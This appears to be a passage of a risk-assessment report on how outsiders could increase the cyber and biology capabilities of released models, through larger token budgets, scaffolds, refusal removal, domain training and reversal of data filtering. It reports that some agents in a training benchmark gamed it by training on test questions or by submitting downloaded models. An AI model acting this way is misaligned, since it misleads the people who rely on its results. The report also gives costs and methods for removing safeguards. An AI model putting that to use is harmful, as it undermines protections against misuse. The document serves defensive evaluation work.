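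No model finished The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. An evaluator could easily have mistaken this gain from further work on the model for the effect of better elicitation.

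Larger token budgets don't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of five models in a later analysis, stopped improving well before 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the skill for the next steps. The newer Mythos Preview also levelled off, but near the top of the range. The three models in between were still improving. Plotting scores against token budget can therefore help distinguish two of the causes of a low score. If the curve is still rising, the model ran short of tokens. If it has levelled off at a low score, more tokens in the same set-up probably won't help.

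The price of a long attempt also varies by model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made much less progress.

The range has no defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. This probably inflates the scores of long attempts in particular, since an agent that uses 100 million tokens may run many hundreds of commands, any of which could get it detected on a real network.

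AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and only about $50 of computing, but also mentions a set-up error that gave the model a head start.

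### Seven benchmarks compared

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger token budgets help outside cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added AISI's existing results, from a partly different set of models, on 71 CTF tasks and The Last Ones.

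The set-up was deliberately simple so that others could repeat it. Each model had a large token budget and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Its history was compacted once it passed 130,000 tokens. A separate model ended the attempt if the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. In half of the attempts, the system told the agent whether each answer was right. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Every model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

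The table compares the budget evaluators usually allow with the largest in the study. The last column shows the average gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
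| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose almost as much per doubling of the token budget as FrontierMath scores. The total gain on TerminalBench was small because its usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench barely changed. These results are averages across models, which differed widely, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

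On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, including o3 from April 2025. The threshold for "still improving" was low: a gain of one percentage point for a tenfold increase in budget. Newer models solved harder CTF tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. But AISI says newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

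McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget, though not for cyber tasks. Ten short attempts raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Work that builds on earlier steps needs a long attempt. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and a few did worse on some benchmarks.

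AISI had warned in its joint study with Irregular that METR's results might not show the same continued scaling on all software tasks. Later figures suggest that the gain from more tokens depends partly on the starting token budget. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI, but SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing beyond 16 million. Longer METR tasks also need more tokens. Scores will therefore level off early on software tests made of short tasks, but may keep rising on tests made of very long ones.

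### Spending on attack and on defence

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured budgets in dollars and compared attack with defence. The attack tasks were 39 Cybench challenges, and the defence tasks were 31 questions from a public exercise in which an analyst searches a fictional company's security logs to investigate break-ins. Most agents could spend up to $2.10 per task. Kassianik and colleagues later worked out what each agent would have scored with a limit of $0.80. This is a reasonable shortcut because the agents didn't know their budgets and so couldn't plan around them.

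| Model | Attack score, $0.80 → $2.10 | Defence score, $0.80 → $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attack much more than defence. Two of the three models fit this, but GPT-5.5 gained more in defence. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve in defence, and GPT-5.5 had little in attack, so the best evidence for a real difference is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had plenty of room in defence and gained nothing. In a separate run with a limit of $4.20, it made about 500 more tool calls but scored less than a point higher. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the important piece of evidence.

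Memorisation may also have flattened the defence results, since a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need a long search to find it. The exercise is old and public, and Opus 4.8 scored 50% from the questions alone, without the logs.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also provides a real example of rising cost per success. With the $0.80 limit, it succeeded in 89 of 117 attempts for about $30, or $0.34 per success. With the $2.10 limit, it succeeded in 101 for about $49, or $0.48 per success. The 12 extra successes cost about $1.50 each. (The paper's own figures are three times higher, because it divides the cost of three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one.)

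A larger token budget does not help when a model refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts before using any tools, and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the testers' account, although other things may have changed between the runs.

### Why feedback matters, and what it means for biology

Capturing a flag immediately confirms that an agent has succeeded. A failed exploit usually produces an error message or some other clue, so a longer attempt gives the agent more chances to use this feedback.

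In a small programming experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026), feedback helped only when the model had enough tokens left to act on it. Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 15 hard coding tasks. With 5,000 tokens per task, it solved 73% by reasoning alone, 78% when it could produce several answers and keep the best, and 93% when it could revise its work in response to feedback. With 1,000 tokens per task, it solved 80% by producing several answers but only 58% by revising.

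McFadyen and colleagues tested feedback more broadly. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The other three benchmarks showed no statistically significant effect. AISI had collected the cyber results only with feedback, so nobody can tell from this study how much of the cyber gain depends on feedback.

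The gains without feedback are also somewhat overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, another model picked out the good answers fairly well on some benchmarks.

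In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment. If each test takes a week, a year provides about 50 results. A hacking agent can get that many in an hour. Laboratory results are also noisy, because clumsy technique can make an experiment fail even when the advice was correct.

None of the seven benchmarks is specifically a biology test, although Humanity's Last Exam includes some biology questions. HealthBench is probably closest to the long written answers in OpenAI's biology tests, and larger budgets made almost no difference to HealthBench scores. That fits the flat result from voting over gpt-oss's repeated answers to biology questions. However, models gained about 8 points without any feedback on Humanity's Last Exam as a whole, which also consists of knowledge questions. McFadyen and colleagues note that the HealthBench result could have other causes, such as a scaffold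 that didn't suit the task or limits in the automated marking.

Biology also includes computer work, such as designing DNA sequences, where software can check parts of the result in seconds. Larger token budgets might help much more with this work than with written questions, although a design that passes a software check may still fail in the laboratory. AISI expects weaker gains wherever feedback is missing, slow or noisy, but it has tested the link between task length and tokens only in cybersecurity and software. An evaluator could partly fill this gap fairly cheaply by running a biology agent benchmark at several token budgets, with and without the checking software.

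### Reporting a curve

A curve of scores over token budgets can show whether the model had reached its limit or was still improving when the evaluator stopped it, which a single score at one budget can't. Readers can also use the curve to see what attackers with different budgets could do, from someone with a few dollars to a well-funded group.

McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of scores for their five non-cyber benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget. They recommend that evaluators report the budget, how many answers the model could submit, and whether it received feedback. They also recommend comparing old and new models across the same wide range of budgets. A comparison at one small budget may understate the newer model's lead.

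The main obstacle is expense. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) says that some evaluations of leading models now require hundreds of millions of tokens, and introduces a tool that stops testing where the estimate is precise and continues where it is not. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks.

Older findings that extra computing power makes little difference may well have been right about the models of 2024, which tended to get stuck early, but they need rechecking before anyone applies them to a new model. The estimate of 367 attempts for gpt-oss-120b also doesn't show what a newer open-weight model could do in one very long attempt.

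The token budget used in testing matters especially when a developer plans to release weights, because token prices tend to fall while the weights remain available. If the price drops tenfold, the same money buys 3.3 more doublings of the token budget. For AISI's hypothetical model, that would add about 18 points to the score with no change to the model or scaffold. A developer should therefore test with the token budget an attacker could afford towards the end of the model's useful life, which may be many times what they could afford at release.

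## What a third party would need to repeat these methods

Anyone who can run a released model can give it a larger token budget, because that takes only money. Adding a scaffold also takes some software skill, and removing refusals takes access to the weights. The extra training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b takes expert data, a working RL system and a lot of computing power. The table ranks the four methods from easiest to hardest to copy.

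| Method | Money | Skill and data | Hardware | Gain measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or repeated attempts | About $10 per attempt of 50 million tokens at AISI | Almost none | Whatever already runs the model | AISI's models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens |
| Ready-made scaffold | Often free to download | Basic software skill | The same | GPT-5's success rate on web-hacking tasks rose from 50% to 59%; weaker models have gained much more |
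| Refusal removal | Hundreds of dollars, or nothing for a copy that someone else has modified | Some machine-learning skill and a small data set | One chip to a few servers, depending on the model | gpt-oss went from 0% to about 63% on Gryphon, with no gain in cyber |
| Domain RL with expert data | Up to seven figures | Strong machine-learning skill, specialists and private data | Hundreds of chips or more | About 5 points or fewer on each of OpenAI's biology tests, and a rise within the margin of error in cyber |

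On Gryphon, domain training was the most expensive method but added far less to gpt-oss's score than refusal removal did. It may add more to a less finished model such as Qwen3-32B, whose cyber score rose by about ten points after Zhuo and colleagues trained it on 486 recorded successful attempts.

### The cost of removing refusals

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about 1%, using one graphics chip and less than $200. The cost seems to have stayed low as models have grown. In April 2026, independent evaluators reportedly cut the refusal rate of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 from 100% to 5% for under $500. That is plausible, since $500 rents 125 chip-hours at $4 an hour, or nearly 16 hours on a server with eight chips.

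If a model refuses a fraction r of the questions and scores q on those it answers, its overall score is S = (1 − r)q. If q stays the same, training that cuts r from 1 to 0.05 raises the score from zero to 0.95q, and removing the remaining refusals would add only 0.05q. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the training also lowered q.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured willingness and knowledge separately in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For willingness, they counted how often a model complied with open-ended dangerous requests. For knowledge, they used a public set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so refusals couldn't lower the score. They multiplied the two figures to estimate what a malicious user could get, which is the same calculation as (1 − r)q.

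Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The model with 1 billion parameters answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the one with 405 billion answered about 85%. If both models went from 5% to 95% compliance, removing the safeguards would add about 50 percentage points for the smaller model and 77 for the larger.

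The real difference is probably bigger, because guessing accounts for more of the small model's score. Random answers to four-option questions score 25%, so the smallest model was 30 points above chance and the largest was 60. The estimated danger of the original, safeguarded models stayed low at almost every size, so a developer that tested only those versions would have seen little of this growth.

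Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions barely changed when the safeguards were removed. However, further training to remove refusals typically lowered the quality of written answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, without training, left quality about the same. OpenAI's own refusal removal also preserved gpt-oss's score on graduate-level science questions, so a competent outsider can probably remove refusals and keep most of a model's skill.

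The estimate has weaknesses. A model might know less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones used as a stand-in, and multiplying the two figures would then overstate the gap. The two model families also had fairly ordinary safeguards. Some people remove safeguards unintentionally, since earlier research found that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. A company could publish a less guarded model while trying only to improve it for the company's own work.

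### Memory, chips and rent

To run a model, a user first needs enough memory to hold it. If the model has P parameters and stores each one in b bits, the memory in bytes is

M = P × b / 8.

At 4 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, needs about 1.4 terabytes. That requires at least 18 H100s, and in practice 24, because servers usually hold eight. Eight newer chips with 192 gigabytes each would also be enough. These figures leave out the working memory needed for long tasks.

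Dombrowski and colleagues' software used 16 bits per parameter. By the same arithmetic, the 405-billion-parameter Llama needed 810 gigabytes of memory, but their eight H100s had 640, so they had to write separate code for a version compressed to 8 bits. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), their summary of the work, says they had tested the training software on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

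Training a model takes more memory than running it. Ordinary full training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the planned changes to the weights and a record of earlier ones. For gpt-oss-120b, that is about 1.9 terabytes, the combined memory of 24 H100s. Methods that train a small addition and leave the original weights unchanged need far less memory, which is one reason refusal removal costs so little.

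A third party can rent the chips instead of buying them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, running gpt-oss-120b on one chip costs $60 to $72 a day, and running the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 24 chips costs $60 to $72 an hour.

In their threat model, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget. At a cautious $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 H100-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for about ten days or eight chips for three and a half years. At the lower prices of $2.50 to $3 an hour, it buys 333,000 to 400,000 hours. Someone seeking 1,000 connected chips would be much more conspicuous than someone seeking eight. Wallace and colleagues don't say what OpenAI's own training runs cost, so repeating the work might take much less than $1 million.

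#### Hosted services

Many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, so a user without the hardware to run a very large model can still use one. LLM Stats, a site that tracks models and prices, lists the open-weight MiniMax M3 at $0.60 per million input tokens. At that rate, an attempt that used 50 million input tokens would cost $30, and often less, because many hosts give discounts for text the model has already processed.

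Using a hosted model nearly removes the hardware barrier for longer attempts and scaffolds, but the host can keep records, block requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Someone who rents bare machines and installs a modified model avoids most of that supervision but has to set everything up. The worst case for a developer is a third party that hosts a version without refusals and sells access to it. Its customers would need neither chips nor skill, so a model's size would keep them from using it only as long as nobody offered such a service.

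### What money does not easily buy

A third party that spent a million dollars renting chips still could not reproduce OpenAI's biology training without the data. OpenAI combined public biology data sets, which anyone can download, with private ones, including one it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It also used data from training Deep Research, its web-research product, and practice material that o3 generated. An outsider could use a current model to write similar practice material, but would still need someone to judge whether it was correct.

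TroubleshootingBench gives an idea of how much work expert material takes. Biologists with doctorates wrote out more than 100 procedures from their own laboratory work and devised three questions for each. Other experts checked them, and 52 procedures were good enough to keep. OpenAI then had 12 more biologists answer one question on each procedure to establish the human score. This produced a test of 52 questions, and a training set has to be much larger.

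RL also needs a grader to decide what earns a reward. In a capture-the-flag task, the grader can be a few lines of code that check for the hidden string. Written biology answers need to be graded by an expert, or by an AI model that follows an expert's marking scheme. A model trained with a poor grader learns to score well with it without becoming better at biology, and an outsider without biologists may have no way to notice.

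The training system has become the easiest part to get. Outsiders can download free software for RL and other kinds of further training, and some companies sell training as a service on machines they have already configured. OpenAI's staff had already found settings that worked on its commercial models, but an outsider would have to find them by trial and error and would probably spend part of the budget on failed runs.

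Lambert (2026) argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the gap is growing. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its first long stage of training on text. Lambert, who heads the research group Trillium Labs, says complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", as the first stage had become by early 2023, although enough funding could solve this. But Lambert is describing how to build a leading general-purpose model. An attacker has the much smaller job of improving someone else's finished model in one field.

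### What outsiders did with gpt-oss

After OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights on 5 August 2025, outsiders needed days to get the models to answer requests they had refused, which was the easy part of what OpenAI had tested. About a week after the release, the researcher Jack Morris published a retrained version of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, that answered requests the original refused and behaved more like a model that had been through only the first stage of training. Other people posted copies with the refusals removed.

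People who publish these modified copies typically report how rarely the model still refuses, and perhaps a few general benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of its skill in biology or hacking. The best measurements of those skills in a modified gpt-oss are still OpenAI's own and SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's retrained model. These results suggest that a carefully made copy of gpt-oss-120b gets most of the available gain on questions like Gryphon's and none in cyber. A carelessly made copy could easily do worse.

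A third party could score the most popular modified copies on biology tests to see whether outsiders preserve a model's skill as well as OpenAI's engineers did. This would be cheap because the larger model runs on one rented chip and evaluators already have the tests. The results would matter more for risk than another measurement of refusal rates.

### Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

An outsider who lacks machine-learning skill can now ask an AI agent to do the work. The most direct test of this is PostTrainBench, in which Rank and colleagues gave agents an untuned model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code, training data or suggested method. The test covered four models and seven benchmarks, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

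In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small model's coding. Its first attempt at training ran out of time after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent restarted with less data, fixed an unrelated software error, and raised the small model's score from zero to 37%. The agent's fees came to $4.62. Rank and colleagues put the chip rental at no more than about $30 a run, so one person could pay for this kind of routine engineering with about $35 or less.

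Across all the tasks, the models tuned by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untuned models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had tuned. Rank and colleagues raised the untuned models' average to 18.1% without any training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. So much of what the agents taught the models was evidently how to answer in the right format.

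| Benchmark | Untuned, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |

The agent did very well at teaching models to call software functions, where a program can check every answer. Another agent reached 89% with one model, compared with 67% for Google's own version of it. Opus 4.6 added almost nothing on the subjects closest to biology, which were health and science, where random guessing scores 25%. However, these models are far smaller than gpt-oss and may not have had much knowledge for training to bring out.

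Agents have improved since then. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9% on PostTrainBench, and by June 2026 MiniMax M3 had reached 37.1%, according to LLM Stats. MiniMax M3 is open-weight, so someone could use it to retrain another model without any company being able to monitor the work or refuse to help.

Human expertise also helps the agents, and once developers have written it into tools, other people's agents can use it. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a set of tools that builds experienced engineers' habits into an agent's workflow, including how to plan, prepare data and check results. On PostTrainBench, agents with these tools consistently did better than agents with only a command line.

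#### Agents that build scaffolds

Agents have done better at building scaffolds, which need no training. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to build scaffolds for weaker ones. The tests were four sets of questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder could see 195 questions with their answers, 5% of the total, and revise its scaffold any number of times before a person ran it on the rest. The best scaffold raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 91%.

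Every builder produced a net gain, and builders that reasoned for longer made better scaffolds. Most of the improvement came from moving work from the weaker model into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and forcing answers into the right format. On one of the four benchmarks, builders found rules that could answer the questions almost mechanically, and the weaker model had not become much better at reasoning. Similarly, the tiny bug-finding model that Riegler and colleagues tested succeeded because of the software around it.

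This evidence doesn't support expecting a 42-point gain in biology or cyber. The story questions have a regular structure that code can exploit, and the builders had correct answers to learn from. Many security tasks offer similar feedback, because a program can confirm a captured flag and an agent can keep adjusting the scaffold until it captures more. In biology, someone has to provide the 195 correct answers. Qian and colleagues also found that the weaker of their two target models gained more, as in the cyber studies, so a strong open-weight model might gain less.

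#### Research skill and research judgement

METR's November 2026 evaluation covers a wider range of AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities in this area are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Much of the engineering in domain RL is coding, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as a relative strength of these models.

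Another METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a task close to what an outsider with a limited budget would face. People spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small and compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how a novice would do against an expert.

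The agents do worse when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An outsider who wants to raise a model's biology skill has to solve a similar problem, because they need a good test to tell whether their training is working.

PostTrainBench gives a similar warning. Some agents trained on the test questions, and others submitted a finished model they had downloaded instead of training one. Rank and colleagues caught this cheating with a second AI model. A novice who saw only the final score might think their model was much more capable than it was.

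### Is expertise still the bottleneck?

People who think the need for expert data and judgement still limits outsiders can point to two other recent results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives early evidence from a new Epoch AI test that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own employees' work, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of its staff.

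These tests are harder than the task an attacker faces. A person repeating OpenAI's work only has to follow an approach that others have described and notice when it fails, without inventing a method or writing a good research report. The biology results support the sceptics more strongly, since even OpenAI's domain training added only a few points. An agent working for a novice would have worse data and no specialist to correct it, so there is little reason to expect it to do better with the same model.

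The need for expertise seems to be a weaker barrier in cybersecurity. Competitions supply thousands of tasks and written solutions, computers can grade the attempts, and agents are good at this sort of repeated trial and correction. Even for gpt-oss, which gained little from such training, an agent could build and test scaffolds that OpenAI never tried. The main costs would be tokens and chip time, and an outsider could tell whether the score was rising without knowing much about hacking.

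## Whether filtering the training data makes repetition harder

Removing refusals takes little work because the hazardous knowledge is already in the model. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by removing hazardous material from the training data. In the formula S = (1 − r)q, refusal training only raises r, whereas filtering lowers q. An outsider who removes a well-filtered model's refusals still has to train it on the missing material before it can answer correctly.

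*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls filtering training data an intuitive countermeasure because models seem to gain most of their core knowledge in pretraining, but it lists filtering as an unsolved problem.

### A model kept ignorant of one subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of AISI and the research group EleutherAI. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. One used the unfiltered data. For the others, software searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology and flagged any that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless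 ones.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge closely related to hazardous topics. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so they made two stricter versions. In one, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on subjects outside biology.

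O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods developers apply after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly broke those protections, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is an advantage for an open-weight model, since harmless retraining can accidentally undo refusals.

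Filtering had little knowledge to remove, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test, only a few points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. A stronger model might infer more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) and found that a change that took little effort could remove most of the filtered model's apparent resistance. Their attacks were much shorter than the original ones, and they still think filtering can be useful.

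### What 305 million tokens cost

A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6PD,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations).

An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion calculations a second at the usual precision, but training typically achieves well under half of that. At 34% of the theoretical rate, one chip does about 336 trillion a second, or 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour. At that speed, the attack would take about 10 H100-hours and cost $42 at $4 an hour.

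Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reached a similar figure from the running time. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues took this as the total for all four training runs, so a single full run would need about 10 chip-hours and cost $50. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has a suitable data set and knows how to train a language model.

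O'Brien and colleagues present the 305 million tokens as an amount of training that their models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the most that recovery takes. If the first description is more accurate, $50 is the price of the longest attack tried so far, and a complete reversal would cost more, though probably not much more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could almost certainly run thousands.

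A few hundred steps on the same model would cost a dollar or two, so filtering made the attack, at $50, many times more expensive. (The refusal removals that cost hundreds of dollars involved far larger models.) But $50 is still a trivial sum, about 1/1,800 of the cost of the computing for the model's original training. Even the gentler filter used about 15 times as much computing to reread documents as the attack did, or 0.83% of the training compute.

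### Viral proteins in models of five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, studied protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights.

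An earlier study had already cast doubt on filtering for biological models. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, retrained Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had filtered out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Less than one H100-hour of training on close relatives let it model a virus species that was not in its training data. Transfer to more distant viruses was much harder. About 29 H100-hours, or $116 at $4 an hour, brought its predictions of mutation effects close to those of a model trained without a filter. But the unfiltered model was of a different kind, and nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to measure how much capability the filter had removed.

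Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. They used five model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and four increasingly broad filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data.

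Filtering hurt larger models more. Removing all viral proteins from the training data made predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins significantly worse only in the two largest models. The average correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.068 in the model with 650 million parameters and by 0.124 in the one with 3 billion. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so the averages may be a poor guide to the effect on other families.

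The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models grew with size because the unfiltered model improved faster. From the smallest size to the largest, its correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. A filtered model can therefore still improve in the filtered subject as developers scale it up, though more slowly.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from their original training data. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered version of the same model. The table compares the cost of recovering the ability to predict missing amino acids with the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, using the same conversion throughout.

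| Filtered model | Computing (exaFLOPs) | H100-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 | 0.24–0.36 | $1–$1.50 |
| Protein model, 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–$15 |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–$79 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters (longest attack) | 13 | 10 | $42 |

The width of each range depends on how often the researchers checked for recovery. They scored the largest model at only four points, so its range is the widest. These cases took the most compute, yet restoring the largest model's ability to predict mutation effects took only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs.

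Retraining the models to recover their performance on viral proteins slightly harmed their performance on other proteins, but too little to matter much to an attacker interested in viruses. At 650 million parameters, the retraining closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats (a unit of prediction error) on viral proteins and raised the error on non-viral ones by 0.011 to 0.026 nats.

### Why OpenAI's comparison is a weak test

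OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from its earlier model GPT-4o, and it cut several biology data sets roughly in half. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs about as well on general science and mathematics but had not had its biology data cut in the same way. They first trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, using the same data they had used on gpt-oss.

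gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest, whereas effective filtering should have made it do worse. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy safety gains, but also that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

Halving a data set is very different from removing a subject, because useful facts tend to appear in many places. If a developer drops half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in five documents has a 97% chance of remaining in at least one (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). The model sees it less often but can still learn it. *Deep Ignorance* tested a much stricter filter, which removed every document that contained two suspicious terms.

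Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short passages in English documents. They found that mistakes make a filter much less effective, although a developer can compensate by removing more borderline material.

The comparison is also weak because o4-mini and gpt-oss are separate models that may differ in many ways besides their biology data. If OpenAI had applied a similar hazard filter to both, comparing them would not show that filter's effect. This would explain how Wallace and colleagues could find no effect from the filtering and still suggest, among their study's limitations, that restoring the filtered documents might help an attacker. A proper test would require training two copies of gpt-oss that differed only in the filter, which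 would be very expensive.

### Scarce data and scarce computing

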